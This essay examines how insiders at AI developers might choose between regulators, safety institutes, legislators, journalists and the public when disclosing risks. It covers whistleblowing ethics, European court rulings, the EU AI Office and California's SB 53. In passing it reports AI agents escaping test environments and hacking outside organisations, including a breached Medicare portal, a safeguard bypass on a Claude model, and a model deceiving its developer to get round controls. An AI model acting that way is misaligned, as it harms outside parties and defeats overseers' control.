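# Choosing between regulators, legislators, the press and the public when disclosing AI risks

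## Who can receive a warning about AI, and what each can do

Some employees of companies that build advanced AI conclude that their employer is doing something dangerous, fail to get it fixed internally, and then tell an outsider. Here, a disclosure means passing information about a danger or wrong at an AI developer to someone outside it without the developer's approval. An insider is the person who makes the disclosure, a current or former employee, contractor or board member who knows of the danger through that role. The channel is the kind of recipient the insider picks: a regulator, a legislator, a journalist, the public or a safety institute (a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to compel or punish developers).

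In a hypothetical case, a tester at an AI developer learns that a new model will go on sale in eight weeks. Her company has publicly promised not to release any model until it has finished testing whether the model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The test is half done, and the early results are unclear. The remaining runs would take ten weeks, so management has cancelled them to keep the release date. She has told her manager and then the head of safety, and both said the date would not change. Her complaint is that no one, including her, knows whether the model is dangerous.

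What can happen in those eight weeks depends on whom she tells. A regulator could demand the test records and perhaps fine the company, if a law covers the broken promise. The staff of a safety institute could run the missing test themselves if the company hands over the model, but they could not order a delay. A legislator could write to the chief executive about it or call a hearing. A journalist could check her story and print it before the launch, and the company would then have to explain itself to customers and investors. She could also post the facts online tonight under her own name, but nobody would check them first or protect her.

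### What a licence does to a warning

In several other dangerous industries, a licensing authority can refuse to let an activity begin or continue, because the law requires its permission. Medicines regulators are the familiar example. In September 1960 an American company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the newly hired medical officer who received the application, found the safety evidence thin and asked for more. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after long use of the drug. She pressed the company to address it and held the application back while she waited. She did not have to prove that thalidomide was harmful. The drug's link to severe birth defects, which hardly anyone suspected at that point, came out at the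 end of 1961, and the company withdrew its application the following March.

The doctor's letter raised a doubt, and under a licensing regime a doubt can be enough to keep a product off the market, because the applicant must first prove that the product is safe. The reviewers also already have the applicant's file, so they can check a warning against the evidence without having to collect it. Delay costs the applicant money, which gives it a reason to answer the warning.

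If a model does not need a licence, it goes on sale on the date the company chose unless somebody intervenes. Anyone who wants to intervene through the law must first find a legal ground, usually a rule that the company has broken or is about to break. They must then obtain the documents and show that the evidence is good enough to survive a challenge in court. An unclear test result, which would hold up a drug, therefore makes it harder to block the model's release.

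Licensing authorities fail too. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 although its reviewers did not fully understand a new flight-control system, and two of the planes then crashed, killing 346 people. A warning can inform an authority's decision whether to grant a licence, but officials may still ignore it.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

No jurisdiction requires a developer to hold a licence before it builds an advanced AI model. China comes closest to requiring one before release.

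The United States has explicitly ruled out licensing under at least one programme. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials choose the models based on their cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) bars interpreting the scheme as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps in the scheme: a developer may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days may be too short to find a problem. The tester's concern about biological weapons might fall outside the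 scheme.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which is partly right, since companies do tend to comply when the White House asks. But in mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, and an insider cannot accuse her employer of failing a standard that nobody outside has seen.

Congress has considered going further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block the release of certain models judged unsafe, along with a right for companies to challenge such decisions in federal court. Under that system, a warning could have gone into something much like Kelsey's file. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had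 stalled. The White House then settled for promises from six companies, which signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

State law is firmer but has a different aim. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under California's approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what they say. If the tester's company wrote its promise into the safety framework that California requires the largest developers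 to publish, the state may be able to fine the company for breaking it, but if the company made the promise only in an interview, she may have no violation to report.

The European Union has the strongest powers to control AI after the fact. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) identifies the EU's AI Office as the direct supervisor of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information and model access, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted or recalled. The European Commission says the office will try "technical compliance dialogues" first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office must identify non-compliance or a serious systemic risk before it can order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw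 or recall a model. The burden of proof therefore rests with the officials, whereas Kelsey could leave it with the applicant.

In China, a provider whose generative AI service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file it with the Cyberspace Administration. Filing includes a security assessment, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the authorities may take down public-facing services that have not completed it. Digital Policy Alert counted 796 completed filings by the end of February 2026, and AppInChina gives 988 by the end of June. For a public chatbot, this is close to needing permission in advance, so a warning that reached officials before a filing went through could in principle delay or block the product's release. But the duty applies only to services offered to the public, so it does not stop a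 company from training a model or using it internally. It also depends on the service's potential to influence opinion, whereas the tester is concerned about a dangerous capability.

### How a government stopped two models without a licensing law

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A warning from researchers at Amazon had prompted the order. They had reported a way round Fable's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them (AP, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

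So a warning can lead to a very fast stop, though the legal basis for this one was improvised. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export-control law. Commerce used a mechanism that lets it impose an export licence requirement on a single company by letter, without notice. The two models were therefore subject to a licence requirement for a few weeks.

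Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the order was lawful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and someone who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, but it applied to foreign nationals of every country. A company sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted its restrictions at the end of June, but left Mythos 5 available only to US organisations it had approved.

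This case offers the tester only limited reassurance. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, and officials already regarded it as a trusted partner. An employee with a folder of test logs has none of that standing. Amazon's researchers could also demonstrate a method that worked, although the two sides disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, compared the result to a cyber weapon, while Anthropic described a handful of minor flaws that other public models could also find. The tester can demonstrate only that a test is missing. The officials also had a theory, though a strained one, that foreign access was itself the offence. It is hard to see which existing federal power an unfinished test would trigger.

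Government pressure without a legal order may be the more realistic hope. The same month, OpenAI temporarily limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers because the administration asked it to, AP reported.

Rozenshtein concludes that Congress would have to write proper standards and a defined process if the federal government intends to switch models on and off. The counterargument in the executive order is that burdensome rules would slow American developers. Until that dispute is resolved, insiders will need something other than such standards to give their warnings force.

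### The channels compared

The table gives the usual position for each channel. Exceptions are large, particularly between countries, and the top row is there for comparison only.

| Channel | Power to compel information | Power to stop or punish | Technical competence | Confidentiality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing authority (none for advanced AI) | Strong: no evidence, no licence | Can withhold permission | High in its own field | Usually good | Slow, but the product waits |
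| Regulator | Yes, within the limits of its statute | Fines; in the EU also restriction or recall | Mixed | Usually good | Often months |
| Safety institute | Usually none; works by agreement with developers | None | High | Usually good, with fewer legal guarantees | Weeks, if it already has the model |
| Legislator | Strong for a committee that can issue subpoenas; a single member can only ask | None directly; can change the law | Low to moderate, depends on staff | Varies by office; hearings are public | Days for a letter, years for a law |
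| Journalist | None | None directly; damages reputations | Varies by reporter | Strong by professional custom, weaker in law | Days to weeks |
| The public | None | None directly; customers, investors and voters may react | Scattered | None | Hours |

The recipients with the most power to act on a warning are mostly not the ones best able to evaluate it. The people best able to judge whether a missing test matters cannot order the company to run it, and a committee that can summon the chief executive may not know what to ask. An insider who can explain the problem in plain words is therefore more useful to a legislator than to a safety institute, which needs the logs.

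Recipients also differ in how much they know. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public can meaningfully see whether companies keep their own safety commitments. Legislators and the public therefore have the most to learn from an insider, but they are also the least able to check what she tells them.

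The table simplifies the legal side of confidentiality. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it, and such laws tend to cover a report to an authority more readily than a call to a newspaper. The fastest channels therefore often leave the insider most exposed to retaliation, which is a problem when the release is eight weeks away.

### Where the choice of channel enters the ethics

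Philosophers dispute the exact criteria for whistleblowing, but a common list runs roughly as follows. The harm that the insider reports must be serious. She should have tried to get it fixed internally, unless that was hopeless or dangerous, and she should have evidence that would persuade an impartial person. She should have good reason to think that the disclosure will help prevent or reduce the harm (the likely-effectiveness requirement). The disclosure must not do more harm than the good she can expect from it, and it must not reveal more, or to more people, than its purpose requires (the proportionality requirement).

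Before the tester considers whom to tell, she can assess how serious the harm is, what she has done to raise it internally and how good her evidence is. She needs a particular recipient in mind to judge whether disclosure would be effective and proportionate. Her test logs include what the model told people who asked about pathogens. A safety institute's staff might be able to use the logs to complete the testing, but posting them online could help someone trying to misuse pathogens, which is the risk she was testing for.

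One common answer is graduated escalation, in which an insider approaches the channels in order from least to most public, moving on when one fails to act. This suits a danger a year away better than one eight weeks away. The tester may also come to expect that no channel will change the release. Telling anyone would then be a futile disclosure, meaning one that the insider expects not to alter the outcome. On a strict reading of the likely-effectiveness requirement, she would have no justification for making it.

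## The requirements of proportionality and likely success

The idea that an insider needs a fair prospect of success before she speaks out owes much to the American business ethicist Richard De George. In 1981 he wrote about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Critics thought Ford's engineers should have warned the public. De George thought this demanded heroism, and he listed conditions under which engineers have a duty to do so.

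### De George's five conditions

Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the list. Engineers and other employees of large companies may go public about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have made their concerns known to their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

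They have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and company policy is wrong; and
5. there is "strong evidence" that publication "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

The last requirement, likely effectiveness, limits only the duty to disclose here. An engineer who expects nothing to change may still go public, but she may also stay silent without blame, since she could well lose her job and it seems unreasonable to demand that when she expects no result.

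De George later gave a milder version of the requirement in a textbook. *A New Whistleblower Ethic (Part 1)* (2016), an essay by someone who had reported wrongdoing at the nonprofit HomeFirst, paraphrases it as saying that the employee must have good reason to expect that a disclosure will bring about the needed changes and that the gain justifies the risk of reprisals against her.

The two wordings can give different answers. Suppose the tester thinks a disclosure has a one in twenty chance of delaying the launch until the test is finished. That is far from strong evidence that disclosure will prevent anything, so she has no duty under the 1981 wording. Under the textbook wording, she might have one if "good reason" can include a small chance of preventing something very bad.

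She also doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. If she puts the chance that it is at one in fifty, and assumes that a finished test would reveal the danger and keep the model off the market, speaking up has a one in a thousand chance of stopping a dangerous release. Whether that chance is worth her career depends on how bad the harm would be. If the potential catastrophe is large enough, almost any chance of preventing it looks worth taking, and the requirement of likely success no longer rules out any disclosure.

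Many people who borrow De George's list apply the requirement of likely success more widely than he did. *When should you blow the whistle*, an article on an ethics website, gives all five conditions as criteria for when whistleblowing is permitted. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* also presents the list as a test of permission, within a framework for minimising harm to everyone involved. On this reading, a disclosure that is unlikely to succeed is wrong, whereas De George treated it as optional. His reasoning does not support the stricter reading. An insider is entitled to risk her own career, and a failed disclosure wrongs somebody only if it harms somebody other than her, which the proportionality requirement already covers.

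Other critics think the list was too strict from the start. The HomeFirst essay attributes the list's strictness to two worries, disloyalty to the employer and damage to the firm and its staff, citing *The Morality of Whistleblowing*, Hoffman and Schwartz's (2015) commentary on De George. It rejects both worries, arguing that a firm that retaliates against dissenters has destroyed any loyalty they owed it, and that if the firm collapses, competitors will take over its legitimate business. The essay also objects that nobody can know beforehand whether a disclosure will do any good. Its author raised ten issues at HomeFirst, and after more than two years, two had led to minor changes.

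We can't conclude much about disclosures in general from one disappointed employee's record, but the point about foresight doesn't depend on that record. It is a serious problem for the 1981 wording, because an insider will rarely have strong evidence of how strangers will react. It is less of a problem for the textbook version, since a person can have good reason to expect something without knowing it will happen.

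The tester does not yet meet even the conditions for permission, because she has spoken to her manager and the head of safety but not to the board. A version of the list in TU Delft course material is less strict. Under it, she need only use as many internal procedures as is reasonable given her own safety and the danger to others, and eight weeks is not long to wait for a board meeting.

A bigger difficulty is that De George wrote about harm that a product *will* do, and she cannot show that the model will do any. The strength of her case depends largely on what she alleges. Her documents could easily convince an impartial observer that the company promised to finish a test and then cancelled it, but not that the model is dangerous.

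### Weighing the harm a disclosure does

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1980) argues that blowing the whistle combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation. As a dissenter, the insider must get her facts right and judge whether disclosure would really benefit the public. She should first look for a quieter remedy because she is breaking faith with colleagues, and she has to be fair to the people she accuses. The tester could meet the fairness requirement by leaving out the name of the manager who cancelled the runs, since nobody needs it to understand the complaint.

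Rahul Sagar, a political theorist who studies state secrecy, adds that an official who leaks secrets should keep the disclosure as narrow in scope and as small in scale as its purpose allows. An insider controls this part of proportionality most directly, because she chooses which pages to hand over. Other parts depend on things she can't decide, such as how the company's investors will react.

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) sets three conditions for leaking classified information. The leak should reveal serious government wrongdoing, or policies that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should normally try lawful routes first, unless they would be useless. The leaker should also take serious precautions to minimise harm, including editing the material and choosing its recipients carefully.

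Delmas then compares two leaks. Edward Snowden gave documents on American surveillance to journalists, who edited them before publication, and she judges his conduct in this respect close to exemplary. Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks more than 750,000 military and diplomatic documents. Prosecutors said that some of the cables identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. Delmas concludes that Manning's lack of care weakens the moral case for the leak but does not necessarily defeat it, because public debate gained so much. She therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree, and a careless disclosure may still be justified.

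Delmas's argument needs adjusting before it fits a company. When leaking state secrets is wrong, she thinks it is wrong because citizens in a democracy have jointly decided who holds which powers, and the leaker overrides that decision. But nobody elected the managers of an AI developer, and the tester is bound mainly by her contract. Delmas finds it implausible that a promise is binding regardless of its content, so the tester's reasons for disclosing have less to outweigh than Snowden's did.

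But her case for disclosure is also weaker. Delmas justifies leaks by appealing to citizens' claim to know what their government is doing, and a company's customers have no such general claim to its internal records. The closest she has to this is that the people who would suffer in an engineered outbreak never agreed to the risk. That seems to me enough to justify revealing the cancelled test, but not everything the company keeps confidential.

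Eric Boot, another philosopher who writes on classified leaks, denies that an employee's individual rights, legal or moral, can justify such leaks. If he is right, the tester cannot defend a disclosure simply by saying she was entitled to speak. She has to justify it by what it does for other people, which makes it more important to settle what a disclosure must achieve.

### The parallel with just war theory

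Just war theory, which concerns when a state may go to war, uses very similar conditions. War must be a last resort, its expected good must be in proportion to its destruction, and it must have a reasonable prospect of success. An insider's internal complaints correspond to diplomacy, and the harm disclosure does to the company, its staff and third parties corresponds to the destruction.

The comparison is useful for proportionality because in both cases people who did nothing wrong may be harmed. Engineers who had no part in cancelling the test could lose their jobs if the launch collapses. The tester has to weigh that loss even if she thinks management deserves the consequences.

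The parallel with war mostly fails for the requirement of likely success. That requirement exists to protect the soldiers and civilians who would die for nothing in a hopeless war, most of whom had no say in starting it. When an insider makes a hopeless disclosure, she usually suffers the most harm herself, and she has chosen to risk it. A poor prospect of success can therefore make a war impermissible, while on De George's original account it only releases an insider from a duty to disclose.

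If, however, the tester posted her logs online and only a would-be poisoner acted on them, her failure would harm other people, as a lost war does. A poor chance of success therefore counts heavily against posting the logs, but much less against revealing only the broken promise.

The requirement of last resort also fits disclosure only imperfectly, because war is drastic however a state begins it, while disclosures range from a confidential call to an official to a post that anyone can read. An insider may be justified in making the call long before she would be justified in publishing the post.

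### Two judgments from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has had to apply these ideas in real cases. It hears claims that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. A tester in London or Paris could rely on its rulings, though they would not help one in California.

The European Court of Human Rights set out its basic test in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. In January 2003 he sent a newspaper two letters that the office had received. In one, the deputy speaker of parliament complained that prosecutors were hampering a good police team and asked the Prosecutor General to intervene personally. Four officers from that team were facing charges of ill-treating detainees, and prosecutors later dropped the case. After the newspaper printed the letters,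 the office dismissed Guja.

The judges considered six things: whether Guja had another channel, how much public interest the information held, whether it was authentic, what damage the disclosure did, whether he acted in good faith, and how severe the penalty was. Going to a newspaper could be justified because Moldova had no procedure for reporting wrongdoing at work, and the Prosecutor General had known about the letter for some six months without showing any sign of resisting the pressure. The judges accepted that the story might have badly hurt public confidence in the prosecutors' independence, but they gave more weight to the public's interest in learning about political pressure on prosecutors. They ruled unanimously for Guja and awarded him €10,000 in damages.

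None of the six criteria covers whether the disclosure itself is likely to work. The judges considered effectiveness only for the alternatives, and their poor prospects helped Guja by showing that the quieter routes were closed. The judges protected him even though his own disclosure achieved little in the short run. The newspaper went to court to force an investigation of the deputy speaker and lost twice.

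The European Court of Human Rights revised its test for protecting whistleblowers in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, where multinational companies were getting very favourable tax deals. A colleague had already leaked thousands of pages about the deals to a journalist, and French television had covered them. In late 2012 Halet gave the same journalist 16 more documents, 14 of them tax returns. PwC dismissed him, and the Luxembourg courts convicted him and fined him €1,000. The appeal judges reasoned that his documents contained no essential, new and previously unknown information, so the harm to PwC outweighed their value. In 2021 a smaller panel of the European Court accepted this reasoning, in what Verfassungsblog (2023) calls a "much contested judgment".

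The Grand Chamber, the court's largest panel, reversed that decision by twelve votes to five. It changed how judges weigh both sides:

- **Harm.** Judges must now count every harmful effect of a disclosure, where before they had looked at the employer's loss. In Halet's case this brought in the reputations of PwC's clients, the public interest in preventing theft, and professional secrecy.
- **Public interest.** Information about unlawful conduct weighs most, followed by conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and then by matters that merely provoke a public debate about whether there is any harm.
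- **Novelty.** A disclosure can serve the public interest even when the debate is already under way, because people sometimes have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts.

The judges found that PwC had suffered some damage to its reputation but saw no proof of lasting harm. The firm's turnover grew after a difficult year. The tax returns showed how well-known companies arranged their affairs, in a form any taxpayer could understand. The judges concluded that the public interest outweighed all the harms combined, and they awarded Halet €15,000 in damages and €40,000 towards his costs.

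The revised legal test both helps and hurts the tester's case. The risk that somebody misuses her logs now counts against publishing them, even though such misuse would not harm her employer. But she would not have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the European Court of Human Rights protects people whose information turns out to be wrong, provided they checked it as carefully as they could. If the law obliges the company to keep its promise, breaking it would fall into the weightiest category. Otherwise, she would have to argue that cancelling the test was reprehensible.

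Four of the dissenting judges thought the category of matters that provoke debate was so vague that almost anything could fit, and that neither insiders nor prosecutors could tell how the law applied. This criticism is somewhat persuasive for AI, where much of what alarms insiders is legal and experts disagree about the danger. Courts are also slow. Guja waited five years for his judgment and Halet more than ten. An insider with eight weeks can use the criteria to examine her own conduct, but she cannot count on a court to protect her in time.

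### Three meanings of success

De George and the Strasbourg judges partly disagree because they have different aims in mind for a disclosure. For De George in 1981, a disclosure succeeds if it averts the harm. A more modest aim is to start an inquiry in which somebody with authority demands and examines the records. A disclosure can also succeed just by informing the people the danger affects. In *Halet* the judges wrote that whistleblowing is also meant to bring about change, but they ruled for Halet largely because his documents helped the public form an opinion. Delmas, too, values leaks for what they add to public knowledge and debate.

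Suppose the tester gives a journalist the company's published promise and the internal message cancelling the runs. The journalist checks them and publishes six weeks later, two weeks before the launch.

The article probably will not avert the harm, if there is one. The missing runs take ten weeks, so even if the company restarted them on the day of publication, they would end eight weeks after the planned launch. Nothing obliges the company to wait for them, and it has already refused to move the date. The article is more likely to prompt an inquiry. An official might ask for the test records the next morning, but would probably still be reading them when the model went on sale. The article does inform people in time. Business customers learn, before they decide whether to buy, that the company has not finished a test it promised to finish, and legislators and investors learn the same.

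So a disclosure can fail De George's requirement and still achieve what mattered in *Halet*. Its aim also affects what is proportionate. A safety institute may need the logs to finish the test, but the tester needs only the two documents to inform the public. Giving a newspaper the logs as well would increase the danger and add little to the public's understanding.

If informing people counts as success, the requirement could become too easy to meet, because nearly every publication informs somebody. A sensible version would count only information that reaches people while they can still use it in a decision. For example, a customer who reads an article two weeks before a launch can postpone a purchase. The same article published a year after the launch would need another purpose, such as getting the next model tested properly.

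### Does the requirement excuse silence where institutions are weakest?

The chance of success depends on who receives the disclosure. An insider can expect results, and so has a duty to speak, where regulators have strong powers and use them. If regulators are weak or absent, the likely-effectiveness requirement releases her from that duty. This seems backwards, because the public needs insiders most where nobody else is checking. The requirement also rewards companies for ignoring warnings, since employees who see every warning ignored will come to think that warnings are useless, and their duty to give them disappears. This reasoning applies especially to AI insiders, who have no licensing authority to turn to.

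De George can partly answer the objection by noting that his requirement never forbids anyone to speak. But the objection is about people who stay silent, and the fact that they were free to speak does not answer it.

Disclosure is usually hopeless only through a particular channel. Delmas describes how Thomas Drake, an official at the US National Security Agency, objected to its domestic surveillance and complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and committees of Congress. Years later he gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act. It dropped those charges just before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. His experience gave others good reason to think official complaints were useless. Snowden went straight to the press rather than stay silent, and Delmas thinks Drake's experience helps to justify that decision.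 The judges in *Guja* reasoned similarly about a prosecutor's office that would not act.

Before an insider uses the requirement of likely success as an excuse not to disclose, she should consider her chances with every recipient she could reasonably approach, including those outside government. She should also count smaller successes. Weak regulators make it harder to avert the harm or start an inquiry, but a newspaper can still inform its readers. Her disclosure can also succeed in combination with others. Halet's documents followed a much larger leak, and the judges valued the combined contribution of the two.

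This answer is demanding for insiders. When official channels fail, it directs them to the press and the public, where the law tends to protect them less. Going there would also break the order of channels that some statutes prescribe. De George's textbook wording allows for this by requiring that the chance of success be worth the risk to the person who speaks. An insider with a family to support and no legal protection may conclude that it is not, and it would be hard to blame her. The objection is therefore partly right, because fewer people have a duty to speak where institutions are weak. Those without a duty remain free to speak if they keep the harm to others small, and they may have reasons to do so that do not depend on success.

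## Reporting to regulators and AI safety institutes

Regulators come closest to having the power to do what an insider wants done. They can usually demand a company's records, and they can punish it for breaking a rule. But officials must first take up the insider's report, and reports about AI tend to stall early.

### How a report moves through an agency

Suppose the tester writes four pages about the cancelled runs. She attaches the company's published promise and the internal message cancelling the tests, but holds back the logs for now.

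At intake, agency staff open a report, record it and decide whether it deserves attention. They may have thousands of others to review. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, received nearly 25,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2024, more than half of them from just two people. A report can also go to the wrong place. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. An employee without OpenAI's lawyers could easily make the same mistake.

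Officials then ask whether the reported conduct might break a law they enforce. If not, they close the file or pass it on. AI reports probably stall here more than anywhere else, because much of what alarms insiders is legal. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from an organisation that supports AI insiders, notes that existing whistleblower statutes were designed for industries with familiar risks and often depend on a violation of the law. Several AI agents have broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, but Fischer and Presta find that none of these breakouts has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in American state law. The main federal hacking statute doesn't fit either, since it requires proof that somebody intended the unauthorised access.

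If officials accept the case, they ask the company for documents, which can expose the insider. Perhaps a dozen people know that management cancelled the biological runs, so the company would infer from a letter about those specific runs that one of them had talked. A request for records of all safety testing on the model would hide her better, but the company would take longer to answer it and officials would take longer to read the response.

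The investigators must then work out what the documents mean, which may require expertise they don't have. Finally, they need a remedy, and the law may not provide the one the insider wanted. The tester wants ten more weeks of testing, but an agency may only be able to impose a fine after the launch.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office launched a whistleblower tool designed for AI insiders in November 2025, and it has the power to act on the reports it receives. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use the tool (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, and officials can ask them further questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

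AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the insider's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The Commission runs a separate complaints form that anybody can use. Its *AI Act Complaints Tool* warns that users must identify themselves, so an insider who picks this form by mistake loses her anonymity.

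The office has set itself deadlines to confirm receipt within seven working days, decide within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If the tester reports today, she should know in about three weeks whether the office will take the case, but the feedback may not come until five weeks after the launch. Officials could act sooner, though they have not promised to.

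Her complaint fits European law better than American law. European law requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents among the risks they must address. The cancelled test therefore matters even if the company made no public promises.

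But the model isn't on sale yet, and the AI Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model reaches the market. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers have already used that exemption to question the office's first big cases. The company could argue that the office has no authority over its unfinished testing until launch day, when it would be too late to delay the launch. Older models raise a different problem, because providers of models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

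Once a case is open, officials start by requesting documents. If the answers are insufficient, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary. A company that refuses to provide the documents or allow the evaluation risks a fine, even if it has broken no other rule. Officials can also negotiate. According to Lawfare, the Commission can make a company's promises legally binding in return for closing the case. A binding promise to finish the biological test would give the tester almost everything she wants.

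The office has moved quickly so far. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. It later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient. An authority without legal powers could not have required more. Still, a request for information is the mildest of the office's powers, and the unit that oversees the most advanced models is small. Lawfare cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In the meantime, the office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts.

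Legal protection depends on where the insider works. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, though according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be slow to implement this extension. The insider needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, and she can report a breach that is very likely to happen as well as one that already has. The directive also regulates the order in which she approaches different channels. A tester in California can use the AI Office's reporting tool too, but AIWI notes that the directive would not protect her from retaliation, because her contract isn't governed by EU law. She would have to rely on the office to keep her identity secret.

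### California and New York

California's law on advanced models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Under the law, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. The Attorney General can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to compel a company to explain itself, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless the company has violated the law. Both authorities could therefore receive a report of a serious danger that involves no violation of the law, and neither might investigate.

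The tester's case, a test that never took place, doesn't look like an incident under the law. The definition covers events such as a catastrophic harm that has already happened, or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls and so increases catastrophic risk. If the promise appears in the company's published safety framework, she would do better to go to the Attorney General and allege that the company is breaking that framework.

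Even then, the company hasn't yet broken its promise, because it said only that it wouldn't release the model before finishing the test, and the model is still unreleased. She can answer that the law also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. If the promise is still on the company's website and management has already decided to ignore it, the statement is arguably false today. She should therefore save a dated copy of the page, along with the message cancelling the runs.

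SB 53 forbids retaliation against a "covered employee", whom Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester qualifies, but a salesperson who overheard the decision would not. She must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises the threshold for catastrophic risk as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Since her test results are unclear, she would be safer basing her claim to protection on the false statement than on the danger.

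A covered employee's protection also depends on whom she tells. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the protected recipients as the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, and colleagues with the power to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services isn't on the list. California's general whistleblower statute might still protect a report to that office, since it covers employees in every industry who tell a government agency about a suspected violation of the law. But writing to the Attorney General gives a covered employee the clearest protection.

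The California Legislature's *CA SB53* gives sensitive material some protection by exempting covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist or a rival company can't obtain them with a records request. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security. From January 2027, both authorities must publish yearly anonymised summaries, which should show for the first time how often insiders use this route.

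Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts the secure channel and the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace among the law's strengths. The tester has little reason to expect a different answer from inside the company, but using the channel would put her concern on record and make it harder for the company to claim later that its leaders had never heard of it.

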